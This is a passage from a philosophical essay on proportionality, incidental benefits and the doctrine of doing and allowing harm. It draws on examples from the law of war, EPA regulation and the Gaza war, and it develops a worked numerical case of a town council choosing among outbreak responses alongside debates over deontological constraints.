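Two official rules take opposite approaches to incidental benefits. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, prohibits attacks that may be expected to harm civilians to an extent "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An army cannot defend an attack under this rule by citing economic growth or scientific advances. Read literally, the rule does not even let the army count civilians whom an explosion saves from criminals.

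Sari (2025), in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*, describes how governments disagreed when they negotiated the rule. Some opposed any such rule because it would in effect permit attacks that killed civilians. Others found the draft too vague. A third group thought a complete ban on incidental harm was unrealistic, since soldiers and civilians are often close together. The governments reached agreement after making the rule subject to duties to take precautions.

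Limiting which benefits can justify a harm protects civilians only if armies interpret the limit strictly. Sari cites a 2024 warning by the International Committee of the Red Cross that some recent interpretations define military advantage more and more broadly while leaving long-term effects out of the harm they count.

McMahan's deeper objection is that military advantage is good only if the army uses it for something good, so an advantage for the Nazis could not justify killing anyone. Hurka also concludes that an army without a just cause cannot satisfy the moral requirement of proportionality. Yet both accept that the law should probably keep applying the same rule to each side. Most soldiers who fight for an unjust cause believe it is just, and they might kill more civilians if the law let them weigh those deaths against the cause. In Bales's terms, Article 51(5)(b) is better as a decision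 procedure than as a criterion of rightness.

### Co-benefits in American regulation

US agencies have a much broader rule for analysing proposed regulations. In Circular A-4, issued in 2003, the White House budget office told them to look beyond direct benefits and costs to important *ancillary benefits* and *countervailing risks*. An ancillary benefit, or co-benefit, is a good effect that is unrelated or secondary to the purpose of the law under which the agency is acting. The circular's example is lower emissions from oil refineries due to stricter fuel-economy standards for light trucks. Any reduction in the safety of the trucks would be a countervailing risk. The Biden administration replaced the circular in 2023, but President Trump reinstated the 2003 version by order in January 2025.

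The best-known dispute over co-benefits concerns the limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted in 2011. The equipment that removes these pollutants also reduces fine particles, which cause heart and lung disease. In its regulatory impact analysis, EPA estimated that the rule would prevent 4,200 to 11,000 early deaths a year, almost all of them by reducing fine particles. The only benefit of reducing mercury to which EPA assigned a dollar value was higher IQ among children whose mothers would otherwise have eaten freshwater fish containing more mercury.

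| Benefits included | Benefits per year | Cost per year | Net benefits per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury only | $4m to $6m | $9.6bn | About −$9.6bn |
| All benefits valued in money | $37bn to $90bn | $9.6bn | About $27bn to $80bn |

The Supreme Court ruled in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) that EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate, but did not decide whether co-benefits could count. EPA concluded in 2020 that they could not justify the rule, partly because of how it read the Clean Air Act. It reversed this conclusion in 2023 and argued that many benefits of reducing toxic pollution are real even though nobody can put a price on them. In February 2026 it repealed tighter limits it had added in 2024 but left the original standards in place.

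Hurka's objection to counting economic benefits does not support the 2020 decision. He denies that money can justify killing people, but the mercury rule's costs are mainly financial and its co-benefits are lives saved. Someone could accept everything he says about recessions and still count every death prevented by reducing particles. The better argument against counting co-benefits is that it might let an agency regulate something Congress never asked it to regulate. That argument is about who should decide, and it does not make the benefits less valuable.

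In its January 2026 analysis of a rule on gas turbines, EPA stopped assigning a monetary value to the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It said that earlier estimates had suggested more precision than the evidence supported, and that it would continue to report the change in emissions. This reason for leaving out a benefit applies even when cleaner air is the goal of a rule. Uncertainty about a benefit is a good reason to give a wide range of estimates, but leaving the benefit out of the total while including the costs has the same effect as valuing it at zero.

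### The Gaza war and the choice of benefits

A recent dispute about Israel's war in Gaza shows how much can depend on which benefits count. McMahan (2024) argues in *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel's Invasion of Gaza, 2023–2024* that Israel had a just cause in principle, because it was entitled to defend its citizens against Hamas, but that the war was disproportionate. He also considers Hamas's war unjust.

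*Proportionality and Necessity in Israel's Invasion of Gaza* (Lucas, 2025) summarises McMahan's calculation in order to criticise it. McMahan supposes that Israel may kill five innocent civilians in Gaza as a side effect of saving one Israeli civilian, although he thinks this ratio too generous. He also assumes that Israel had killed no more than 24,000 innocent civilians. The war would then have been proportionate only if it prevented Hamas from killing at least 24,000 ÷ 5 = 4,800 Israeli civilians. Hamas killed 695 Israeli civilians in the attack of 7 October 2023.

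Lucas objects that McMahan counts only lives and leaves out deterrence, regional stability, the prevention of future atrocities and the defence of Israel's sovereignty. Lucas thinks that if Hamas had merely occupied part of Israel after everyone there had moved to safety, Israel would still have been justified in responding with force, even if some innocent people in Gaza died as a result. Similarly, Britain was right to fight Nazi Germany even if Hitler wanted political control more than he wanted to kill British civilians. If such goods count, Israel's response could be proportionate without saving 4,800 lives.

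In *Israel's War Against Gazans*, McMahan (2025) accepts that goods other than lives count, and says he focused on deaths because they are obviously important. But he denies that these other goods outweigh the deaths. He considers it deeply implausible that Hamas could threaten Israel's sovereignty, and he expects any deterrence to weaken when Israel's government changes. He also argues that anyone who counts more kinds of benefit must count more kinds of harm too. According to the figures he cites, the war had wounded about 170,000 people by October 2025. It had also left many homeless and caused widespread malnutrition.

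Lucas and McMahan therefore disagree more about the size and likelihood of the benefits than about which benefits count. If lives saved are the only benefit, the verdict depends on whether the war saved 4,800 people. If sovereignty and deterrence are included, it also depends on how much the war did to secure them and how many deaths they could justify.

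## Doing harm and allowing harm

Once the council counts the 12, vaccination saves 16 more people than isolation and kills 5. That is clearly a gain if killing a resident is no worse than failing to save one. But according to the *doctrine of doing and allowing*, doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. Rejecting the doctrine would mean revising much of everyday morality. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* quotes Philippa Foot's example: people do not think keeping back money meant for Oxfam is as bad as committing murder to pay for a winter coat.

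### Doing and intending

The doctrine of double effect concerns what an agent aims at, while the doctrine of doing and allowing concerns how her conduct leads to the harm. An agent may intend a harm or merely foresee it, whether she does it or allows it.

| | Intended harm | Harm as a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Doing harm | A man drowns a child to inherit his money | A driver swerves to avoid killing several people and kills one |
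| Allowing harm | A man lets a child drown to inherit his money | A rescuer taking two injured men to hospital does not stop to save a third |

The 5 vaccine deaths are harm done, like the death of the driver's victim, while the outbreak deaths that isolation fails to prevent are harm allowed, like the death of the man the rescuer leaves behind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* separates the distinction between doing and allowing harm from several others. Avoiding killing is usually easier than saving a life, but not always. Throwing someone a life preserver takes little effort, while a driver whose brakes have failed may have to cling to a tree to keep his vehicle from hitting a pedestrian. Killing is also not, by definition, worse than letting die. Killing in self-defence is permissible, and parents who let their children starve do something appalling.

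An agent who allows harm can also be a cause of it. When a houseplant dies because its owner fails to water it, that failure is a cause of its death on most current theories of causation. The difference between doing and allowing harm must therefore lie in how the agent contributes to the harm, rather than in whether the agent causes it.

### Sequences, actions and movements

Foot started from the idea that a death results from a particular sequence of events, like the one a coroner identifies. On her analysis, someone does harm if they start the sequence or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They merely allow harm if they fail to stop the sequence or remove something that would have stopped it. Foot did not equate doing harm with acting. In her view, an actor who fails to turn up for a performance generally spoils it, rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled.

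Quinn objected to Foot's analysis with the case of a man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. The man only allows the death, yet it seems odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger when the man left. Woollard replies in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* that the timing is irrelevant if the sequence leading to the harm is suitably independent of the agent. But this cannot mean causally independent, because the neighbour would have lived if the man had stayed. Foot's analysis is incomplete until someone explains what kind of independence matters.

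On Quinn's analysis, an agent does harm if her most direct contribution to the harm is an action, and allows harm if that contribution is an inaction. The rescuer who drives past the third man is acting, but her driving contributes to his death only by explaining why she does not save him. Quinn made an exception for a passenger who could stop a train before it hits someone but lets it continue because it is taking her where she wants to go. He thought she kills the person on the track, with the train acting on her behalf.

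Quinn did not explain what makes something an action. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that one could describe pushing a boulder as failing to leave it alone. Bennett's analysis avoids this problem by considering all the ways the agent could have moved. She does the harm if most of those movements would not have led to it, and allows it if most of them would have. Someone who pours salt on a slug kills it, because nearly anything else she could have done would have left it alive. Someone who leaves a slug in the path of a car allows it to die, because most of her other movements would not have saved it either.

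Quinn tested Bennett's analysis with two cases in which it implies the opposite of what most people would say. In the first, unless Henry moves, dust will settle on a circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Almost any movement would save Bill, so the analysis implies that Henry kills him by keeping still. In the second, any movement by Henry will trigger a motion detector and kill Bill, so the analysis implies that if Henry waves his arm, he merely allows Bill to die.

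Bennett replied that a person can do harm by keeping still. If someone is sitting on your chest and you will suffocate unless he moves, he kills you by staying where he is. This shows that keeping still does not always count as allowing harm, but setting off a bomb by waving an arm is nonetheless killing.

Frances Howard-Snyder found a different problem. An assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor, knowing that a second assassin is ready to shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Nearly everything Sassan could have done would have ended in Victor's death, so Bennett's analysis seems to imply that Sassan only allowed it. Woollard's repair, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, is to ask whether most of the agent's possible movements would have left the relevant fact about his *behaviour* unchanged. Most of Sassan's possible movements would not have involved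 pulling the trigger, so he does the harm. The repair makes no difference to Henry's cases.

Even if Bennett's analysis were correct, it would give the doctrine little support, because it is hard to see why the number of other movements open to an agent should affect how wrong her conduct is. Bennett accepted this conclusion and explained why killing seems worse than letting die. If most movements would avoid a harm, avoiding it is usually easy, and people rightly think it worse to cause a harm they could easily have avoided.

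### Removing a barrier

Foot's and Quinn's analyses conflict when an agent actively removes something that protects the victim. McMahan discusses such cases in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993). In one, a firefighter places a net under a man who is jumping from a burning building. If the man's enemy takes the net away, the enemy seems to kill him. But if the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people, he seems to let the man die. An enemy who sneaks into a hospital and unplugs a patient's life support kills the patient, but a doctor who switches it off with official approval lets the patient die.

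On the usual reading of Foot, all four agents allow harm because they only remove an obstacle to it. On Quinn's analysis, all four do harm because they act. McMahan proposes that removing a barrier counts as allowing harm only if

1. the agent provided the barrier, and
2. it either needs further effort from the agent or has not yet started to work.

The firefighter provided the net, and the man has not yet landed in it. The enemy provided nothing.

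Samuel Rickless objects that the enemy's malice distorts people's judgment, so Woollard gives both agents the same motive. Suppose a man moves a net away from someone who is jumping so that it will catch his wife, Violet, instead. If the net is his, he merely declines to let the jumper use it. If it belongs to the jumper, he does harm, and he acts wrongly even though he wants only to save his wife.

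Some philosophers put removing a barrier in a third category, enabling harm. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think people should sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it. This might suit the nets, but it would be odd to apply it to every barrier. Jonathan Schaffer points out that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet essentially by removing a barrier, and shooting someone is a standard case of doing harm.

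Woollard (2013) argues in *If This Is My Body* that McMahan's conditions leave out ownership. Suppose the interest on your savings goes to a poor village each month, and the villagers have lived on it for a year. The aid is working and needs no further effort from you, but if you withdraw your savings, you still only allow the villagers to go hungry. If the savings belonged to the villagers, you would be doing harm by taking them.

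### Woollard's analysis

Woollard, like Foot, gives an analysis based on sequences, and she makes ownership part of it. She calls a fact *substantial* if it is the sort of fact that can be a link in a sequence, like a boulder's rolling down a hill. Negative facts, such as the absence of a wall at the bottom, are normally background conditions. An agent does harm if a fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence that leads to the harm. He merely allows harm if his behaviour is relevant only as a background condition.

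In her examples, Bob will die of a snakebite unless he reaches hospital quickly, and Victor is trapped on a hillside below a boulder.

| What Bob does | What links this to Victor's death | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the boulder out of his way | The boulder rolls downhill | Doing |
| Does not park his car in front of the rolling boulder | No car is in the way | Allowing |
| Drives his own car out of the boulder's path | No car is in the way | Allowing |
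| Drives Victor's car out of the boulder's path | Victor's own protection is gone | Doing |

The absence of a car is a negative fact in the last three cases, but it is part of the sequence only in the last one, because the car belongs to Victor. Some readers will object that the distinction should be purely factual, and that this makes it depend on the moral question of who is entitled to what. Woollard accepts that it does. She thinks the distinction is about intruding on other people, and whether Bob intrudes on Victor depends on whose things he affects.

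Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, tests a later version of the analysis in which an absence is also substantial if it goes against what people normally take for granted. This version explains how the actor does harm, because audiences expect actors to turn up. But suppose people in a long war have grown used to bombs that burn up the oxygen in the air. Someone who suffocates people with such a bomb plainly kills them, even though the lack of oxygen no longer surprises anyone.

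Blair adds that even a stabbing kills through an absence, since the victim dies because no blood reaches his brain. Woollard could treat the stabbing like Victor's car, because the victim's blood belongs to him. The bomb case is harder because nobody owns the air, although each person may have a claim to the air around him.

These disputes do not matter in the council's case. When the council vaccinates the residents, it starts a sequence that kills 5 of them. It does so by an action, most of its other options would not have killed them, and the vaccine acts on their own bodies. All four analyses therefore count these deaths as harm the council does, and the same is true of the immune man. All four count the outbreak deaths that the council does not prevent as harm it merely allows.

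### The bathtubs

In 1975 James Rachels tried to show that the distinction has no moral importance in itself. In his first case, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. In the other, Jones comes to drown his cousin but finds him already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels's argument has three steps:

1. The cases are exactly alike except that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
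2. What Smith does is no worse than what Jones does.
3. Therefore killing is not in itself worse than letting die, and when it is worse, something else explains why.

Rachels applies this conclusion to famine relief in *Killing and Starving to Death*. He argues that letting people die by not giving money is just as bad as killing them.

Scott Hill challenges the first step. Jones could choose between killing the boy and letting him die, but Smith could not simply let his cousin die. Hill imagines a man who finds his cousin drowning and chooses to kill him instead of letting him drown. This seems worse than what either Smith or Jones did, and Hill thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. Frances Kamm challenges the second step. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith if that would bring his cousin back to life, but not to kill Jones for the same purpose.

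Quinn accepts that Smith and Jones are equally bad, but replies that the doctrine is about how much it takes to *justify* harm, and neither of them has any justification. Quinn compares your right against the police entering your home without permission with your right against a neighbour doing so. It takes less to justify entry by the police, but an unjustified break-in by them is at least as bad. Similarly, killing could need a much stronger justification than letting die even if the two are equally wicked when unjustified.

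Kagan's reply applies to every argument of this kind. Rachels assumes that if a factor matters at all, it must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan traces this to what he calls the *additive assumption*, that the moral status of an act is the sum of each factor's separate contribution. But factors can combine in other ways. Dryness usually makes a great difference to whether a match will light, but it makes none in a room without oxygen. Comparing wet and dry matches in that room would not show that dryness never matters.

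Kagan, who himself rejects the distinction, concludes that neither Bob's case nor the bathtub cases can settle whether doing harm is generally worse than allowing it. A defender of the doctrine might cite Bob's case, where pushing the boulder seems much worse than failing to stop it. But by the same reasoning, the bathtub cases would show that doing harm is not worse.

Pairs of cases can still show that a factor matters in some situations. Kamm imagines a trolley heading for five people, with five others on the side track. If doing harm and allowing it were morally the same, a bystander could just as well turn the trolley as leave it alone. But nearly everyone would say she must leave it alone. Kamm's case suggests that even if a bystander may turn a trolley from five people towards one, as some people think, the larger number saved has to outweigh a reason against turning it.

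### Owning one's body

Quinn defends the doctrine by using rights to explain why this difference should matter. Doing harm violates a negative right, which is a right against interference, while allowing harm can at most violate a positive right to be helped. Quinn argues that negative rights must be harder to override than positive ones if a person's body is to be his own.

He imagines a morality in which anyone may injure or kill a man whenever others stand to gain more than the man would lose. The man would sometimes be safe, but only because others' gains happened not to exceed his loss, never because he had refused. He would have no real say over his body, which would seem to belong to the community. For his say to mean anything, it must sometimes prevail over the greater needs of others.

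Quinn argues that some claims need priority, but Howard-Snyder objects that this does not explain why the protected rights should be negative ones. A morality could instead give priority to rights over the upper half of the body, or to the rights of children. Those choices would be arbitrary, but Quinn has not identified any feature of negative rights that makes his choice better.

Woollard supplies the missing feature by distinguishing two kinds of imposition. An agent *causally* imposes on a victim when a sequence of substantial facts leads from her behaviour to an effect on something of his. A victim *normatively* imposes on an agent when morality requires her to use her own body or belongings for his sake. Your car would not really be yours if others could damage it whenever they needed to, or if you had to lend it to whoever needed it most. Owning something therefore requires protection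 from both kinds. A constraint against doing harm protects people from causal imposition, and a permission to allow harm protects them from normative imposition. A constraint that protected only the upper half of the body would not be enough, because it would leave the rest at other people's disposal.

This answers Howard-Snyder, but a critic can question what owning a body requires. A drowning man loses the use of his body as completely as a man someone has drowned, so the critic could say that a person's body truly belongs to him only if others must help him keep it alive. Woollard would reply that this gives him authority over the rescuers' bodies too. The reply is convincing when the rescuer would lose her life or an arm, and less so when she would only get her coat wet. Woollard does not claim that the protection is absolute. In her example, your car still belongs to you if you must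 use it to take a stranger with a heart attack to hospital, even if the journey damages it.

The second half of her argument hardly applies to a town council. Private people may refuse to spend their savings on strangers because the savings are theirs, but the council holds public money for the sake of the residents, so it has much less freedom than a private person to let them die. The residents' bodies belong to them, so the constraint against harming them still applies in full.

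McMahan remains uneasy about the whole distinction. In a passage from his 1993 article that appears in *doing and allowing*, he imagines a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. He finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than all the extra life that will be lost. On Quinn's view, this comparison is wrong because the constraint protects the victim's authority over his own life, not the agent's record. Other critics object that the doctrine would make people as inactive as possible, because almost any act may cause harm in the distant future.

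### The poisoner's warning

The doctrine is harder to apply when an agent can still prevent harm from something she did earlier. Suppose a woman put poison in a teapot this morning, and a man will drink from it this afternoon unless she warns him. If she says nothing, she will have killed him, but her silence is not itself an act of killing. Jason Hanna describes it as failing to prevent her past behaviour from becoming a killing.

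Hanna's cases suggest that her silence is worse than merely allowing a death but not as bad as killing. If she can either warn the man or save five strangers from drowning, it seems that she must warn him, although one should normally save five people rather than one. If instead five people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them only by driving over an unconscious man on a narrow mountain road, it seems wrong to kill him, although someone who must kill either one person or five should kill the one.

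Ingmar Persson argues that defenders of the doctrine cannot easily explain this. If what an agent does *now* matters most, the poisoner should not give warning her victims priority over saving the five swimmers. If it matters most whether the harm comes from her or from someone else, she should be willing to drive over the man to prevent five killings of her own. He finds it mysterious that the present should have special importance, and he thinks it self-indulgent to care more about one's own rights violations than about everyone else's.

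The charge of self-indulgence seems unfair in the poisoner's case. The man at the teapot has a complaint against her that the swimmers lack, because she put him in danger. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window should repair it before improving another neighbour's house, and her reason need not be to keep her own conscience clean. But the duty to repair a harm does not entitle the poisoner to harm the man in the road.

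Charlotte Unruh points out that people face a similar choice when they decide whether to limit the effects of their past carbon emissions. The council would face such a choice if it vaccinated the town and then learned that a drug could save the 5 residents who had reacted badly. It would have a stronger duty to give them the drug than to give it to other patients who needed it just as much.

### Omission bias

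Psychologists call the tendency to judge harmful omissions less harshly than harmful acts *omission bias*. Yeung, Yay and Feldman measured it in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), a meta-analysis of 49 effects from 21 samples in 13 articles. The average difference was 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The difference was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions.

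The interval is wide, and tests for publication bias gave mixed results, although the effect remained after most of the corrections. There were too few studies to show clearly when the effect is stronger or weaker. After compensating for this, the researchers found signs that it depends on the agent's responsibilities, whether people are judging themselves or others, the type of outcome and the design of the study. Yeung's earlier abstract, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, also covers 21 samples from 13 articles but gives an estimate of 0.80, so the figure seems to depend heavily on the method of analysis.

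The data do not show that people are making a mistake, although the word "bias" suggests it. If doing harm really is harder to justify than allowing it, people who judge it more harshly are right. The studies also compare acts with omissions, a slightly different distinction from that between doing and allowing. A doctor who switches off life support acts, but on McMahan's view he may only be allowing a death.

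*When taking action means accepting responsibility* reports that parents with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority, and links this to their expecting to feel more to blame for any side effects. If the disease is more likely to harm a child than the vaccine is, the parent should choose the vaccine, because the same child bears both risks. Refusing it doesn't protect the child's rights against anyone. The council, however, is choosing for many different people, some of whom will lose so that others can gain.

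Another challenge comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's experiments on wording. They asked people to choose between two treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described one plan as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When they described the same plan as one under which 400 would die, only 22 per cent chose it. Some critics infer that killing seems worse than letting die only because people see killing as a loss and saving as a gain.

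Kamm answers with a case in which everyone faces a loss. A driver is taking five healthy people to get an anti-venom before poisonous snakes reach the town, and one healthy person is blocking the road. It still seems wrong to drive over him. This suggests that loss aversion cannot explain the whole difference, though it may well explain part of it.

### Giving caused deaths a weight

The simplest way to include the doctrine in the council's sum is to count each death the council causes as equal to *w* deaths it fails to prevent. If the council did nothing, 112 people would die of the two diseases. The next table divides the deaths under each option into those the council causes and those it allows.

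| Option | Caused | Allowed | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 5 | 20 | 112 − 20 − 5w = 92 − 5w |
| Plasma | 1 | 10 + 12 = 22 | 112 − 22 − w = 90 − w |
| Isolation | 0 | 24 + 12 = 36 | 112 − 36 = 76 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 112 | 0 |

With w = 1, the scores are the plain sums of lives. Isolation scores higher than vaccination once w exceeds 3.2 (where 92 − 5w = 76), and higher than plasma only once w exceeds 14 (where 90 − w = 76).

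| Option | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3.2 | w = 10 | w = 14 | w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 87 | 82 | 76 | 42 | 22 | −8 |
| Plasma | 89 | 88 | 86.8 | 80 | 76 | 70 |
| Isolation | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 |

A council should still prefer vaccination to isolation if it thinks killing is twice as bad as letting die, but not if it thinks killing is four times as bad. It cannot get this weight from the experiments on omission bias, which measure how far apart people's ratings are, not how many deaths allowed would be as bad as one death caused.

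No weight gives the result many people want, which is to permit vaccination and forbid plasma. Plasma kills one person and vaccination kills five, so plasma's lead over vaccination, 4w − 2, grows with the weight the council gives to killing, from 2 at w = 1 to 54 at w = 14. A weight above 14 would put plasma behind isolation, but it would also rule out a much safer vaccine. A vaccine that killed only 2 residents and had the same benefits would score 92 − 28 = 64 at w = 14, which is already less than isolation.

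The weight needed to protect the immune man also depends on the council's other options. If isolation were impossible, plasma would be the best option at any weight from 1 to just below 90, and at 90 doing nothing would be equally good.

Hanna's judgments about the poisoner would require a weight above 25. If the poisoner must warn one victim rather than save five swimmers, letting her earlier act kill him must count for more than five deaths merely allowed. If she may not drive over one man to warn five victims, killing him must count for more than five times as much as letting her earlier act kill a victim. At w = 25, vaccination scores 92 − 125 = −33, so if it were the only way to fight the outbreak, the council should do nothing and let 112 people die. That is very hard to accept, especially if the residents have agreed to the vaccine. The problem, as Kagan's point about the additive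 assumption explains, is that using a single weight means assuming that causing a death makes the same difference in every setting.

The council could use different weights for different killings. If it counted each vaccine death as 2 and the death of the immune man as 20, vaccination would score 82, isolation 76 and plasma 70. But the council does harm in both cases, so the distinction between doing and allowing harm cannot explain why his death should count ten times as much as a vaccine death. The reason would have to be that the council uses him without his consent, and someone who objects to that may not think any weight, however large, properly expresses the objection.

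## Constraints on action and when they may be overridden

A constraint would protect the immune man even if killing him were the only way to stop a neighbouring town from killing five people in the same way. Robert Nozick explained this feature in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by comparing two views of rights. The first, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights", treats every violation as bad and aims to keep the total as low as possible. Officials who followed it could punish an innocent man to calm a mob that was about to violate the rights of many others. The second treats rights as *side constraints*, which limit what an agent may do in pursuing any goal, including protecting rights.

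A utilitarianism of rights is still consequentialist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) points out, because it changes only what counts as a good result. Nozick rejected it because people lead separate lives. Someone may put up with a painful visit to the dentist to avoid worse pain later. But a man who dies so that others can live gets nothing in return, and no larger being made up of him and them benefits overall. This argument faces a difficulty, because the neighbouring town's five victims lead separate lives too.

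### The paradox of deontology

Samuel Scheffler turned this difficulty into a general challenge, which philosophers call the *paradox of deontology*. Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, asks how it can be rational to forbid an objectionable act that would minimise the number of equally objectionable acts and make no other moral difference. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

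1. Violations of a constraint are morally objectionable, in the sense that it would be better if none occurred than if any did.
2. If so, it is better that fewer occur than more.
3. If a goal is desirable and one of two options is certain to achieve it better, then, other things being equal, it is rational to choose that option.
4. Sometimes one violation would prevent five others that are just as serious, and would make no other moral difference.
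5. In such cases, it is rational to commit the one violation, but the constraint forbids it.

Scheffler calls the principle in the third step *maximising rationality*. He stresses that people need not be consequentialists to accept it, since people reason this way all the time, and egoists do so when they pursue their own advantage. He does not separate the second step from the first, but the argument needs both.

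The paradox arises only when other agents, or the same agent at another time, will break the same rule. The outbreak does not raise it, because a virus cannot violate anyone's rights. If the council spared the immune man, it would allow more deaths but not more violations.

### Replies to the paradox

Many deontologists reply that a constraint gives each agent an aim about her own acts. The council's aim is not to kill anyone itself, and it fully achieves this by sparing the man. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, describes the common view about a woman who could stop two other people from violating two victims only by violating a third person herself. On this view, she has the same obligation as the other two, and preventing them from breaking theirs does not justify breaking her own.

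Scheffler doubts that this is enough. If killings did not matter from any point of view that takes in more than the agent's interests, it would be hard to explain why someone who could profit from a killing should hold back. A deontologist therefore has to agree that killings are objectionable from such a point of view. But then her duty not to kill seems to derive from what is objectionable about killing, and five killings involve more of that than one. An egoist avoids the problem because he never claimed that other people's advantage mattered. The reply also does not cover cases in which an agent could kill one person now to prevent herself from killing five later. To forbid this, the constraint would have to concern what she does now, which is the feature Persson found mysterious in the poisoner's case.

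Frances Kamm replies that people have a high moral status, which she calls inviolability, and that this status depends on what others may do to them rather than on what happens to them. If the neighbouring town kills its five victims, it wrongs them, but they remain people whom nobody was permitted to kill. If the council were permitted to kill the immune man to prevent those killings, everyone would be less inviolable, including the five. Permitting one violation to prevent more would therefore deny the status that makes violations so serious. In a doctoral thesis, Bruns (2021) develops a similar account that gives people's moral standing priority over what might happen to them.

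This explains how someone who cares equally about everyone could still accept a constraint. But Shelly Kagan objected that inviolability is only one kind of status. If others may kill one person to save five, each person is easier to sacrifice but also has a stronger claim to rescue, which is arguably a high status too. Kamm needs to show that being inviolable matters more than having this stronger claim. Another worry is that even if it would be very good to be inviolable, it does not follow that anyone is inviolable.

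Other philosophers deny that constraints rest on the badness of violations. Philippa Foot argued that talk of better and worse states of affairs has a place in morality because benevolent people aim at the good of others, but that justice limits what they may do for that end. When justice forbids an act, she thought, one can no longer ask whether the act and its results would make a better state of affairs than not doing it. A benevolent person wants fewer people to die, but does not want anyone to kill to minimise killings.

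Scheffler gives three reasons for doubting this. People seem to understand the question that Foot rules out, because they often describe a dilemma by saying that violating someone's rights would produce better results. The paradox can also be stated without mentioning states of affairs, by counting violations. And if the consequentialist's question were meaningless or question-begging, it would be hard to explain why it troubles so many people who are not consequentialists, as Foot admitted it did.

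A more modest version of Foot's idea seems more promising. The immune man has a claim against the council that it not kill him. The five have the same claim against the neighbouring town, but against the council they have only a claim to be helped. The council therefore does not face six equal claims, and protecting the man is not a strange way of pursuing a goal it shares with the five. This answer depends on the doctrine of doing and allowing, because it assumes that a claim against being killed is stronger than a claim to be helped. It therefore resolves the paradox only for people who already accept that doctrine.

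A more radical response is to reject the second step and deny that wrongs to different people add up to anything worse. But then harms to different people would presumably not add up either, and there would be no reason to save five people from a trolley rather than one. Scheffler leaves the matter open. He allows that maximising may not be the whole of rationality, but he thinks a defender of constraints has to show what else rationality involves, and not just point out that constraints seem natural.

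### Absolute constraints

These replies don't settle when, if ever, bad consequences can override a constraint. An absolute constraint holds however bad the consequences. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Anscombe appealed to an absolute constraint in opposing Truman's honorary degree, and she thought it corrupt even to treat the execution of an innocent person as an open question.

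Absolutism is attractive because nobody has to decide how many lives would justify a murder, and officials who believe that no number would cannot justify one to themselves by exaggerating an emergency. Its main difficulty is extreme cases. In *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, Johnson (2019) imagines that a series of nuclear devices will kill everyone between Washington and Boston unless an agent, Janik, retrieves a detonator that someone has placed inside an innocent bystander. Retrieving it will kill the bystander. An absolutist has to forbid this, just as she forbids a surgeon to kill a healthy patient whose organs would save five others.

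Anscombe's refusal to consider such cases does not help Janik, who has to decide what to do. Bernard Williams thought that they lie beyond morality and perhaps beyond reason, but he seems to have expected people to do what averts the catastrophe. One could also say that Janik would act wrongly but deserve praise for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this combination odd because it gives an agent no guidance on whether to avoid the wrong or earn the praise.

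Absolute constraints can also conflict. If killing and letting die were both absolutely forbidden, a doctor with one dose of a drug and two dying patients could not avoid doing wrong, though Kant held that a conflict of duties is inconceivable. Absolutists make such conflicts less likely by forbidding only intended killings, or only harm that the agent does. An agent can then usually comply with every constraint by doing nothing. But narrower rules are easier to get round by redescribing a plan, and much then depends on distinctions such as that between draining a man and killing him.

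### Overriding thresholds

Most people who believe in constraints would let Janik act. Kagan calls such people moderate deontologists, and others call their view *threshold deontology*. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander 2000) describes Michael Moore's view that one may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others. If the number is large enough, Moore holds, doing so becomes permissible and perhaps obligatory, especially when it averts something horrible and does not merely make people better off.

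The overriding threshold is the amount of good at which this happens. If A is an act that would break the constraint and B is the baseline, A is permitted only if

G(A) − G(B) ≥ T

where G(A) is the good that the act would do, G(B) is the good in the baseline and T is the threshold. G includes losses as well as gains, but it leaves out the harm that the constraint forbids, because the size of T already reflects how hard that harm is to justify. An absolute constraint has no T that any amount of good could reach, while a utilitarian sets T equal to the harm itself.

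T cannot be the same for every breach of every constraint, as it is in the simplest version, because it should take far less to justify bruising a man than killing him. On a *sliding* scale, T rises with the seriousness of the wrong. It must also rise with the number of victims. Suppose that only plasma would help the town, and that one immune man's plasma would save 90 people and a second man's would save 10 more. If T were 50 however many people the council killed, the council could kill both men. Requiring 50 lives saved for each man killed would also allow this, because the two deaths together would save 100. The council has to test each killing separately, which rules out killing the second man because his death would save only 10 more people.

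Someone who offers a *lesser-evil justification* claims that the good at stake has reached the threshold. McMahan writes in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law* that the "necessity" defence in criminal law resembles this justification but can in principle succeed even when the act prevents only slightly more harm than it causes.

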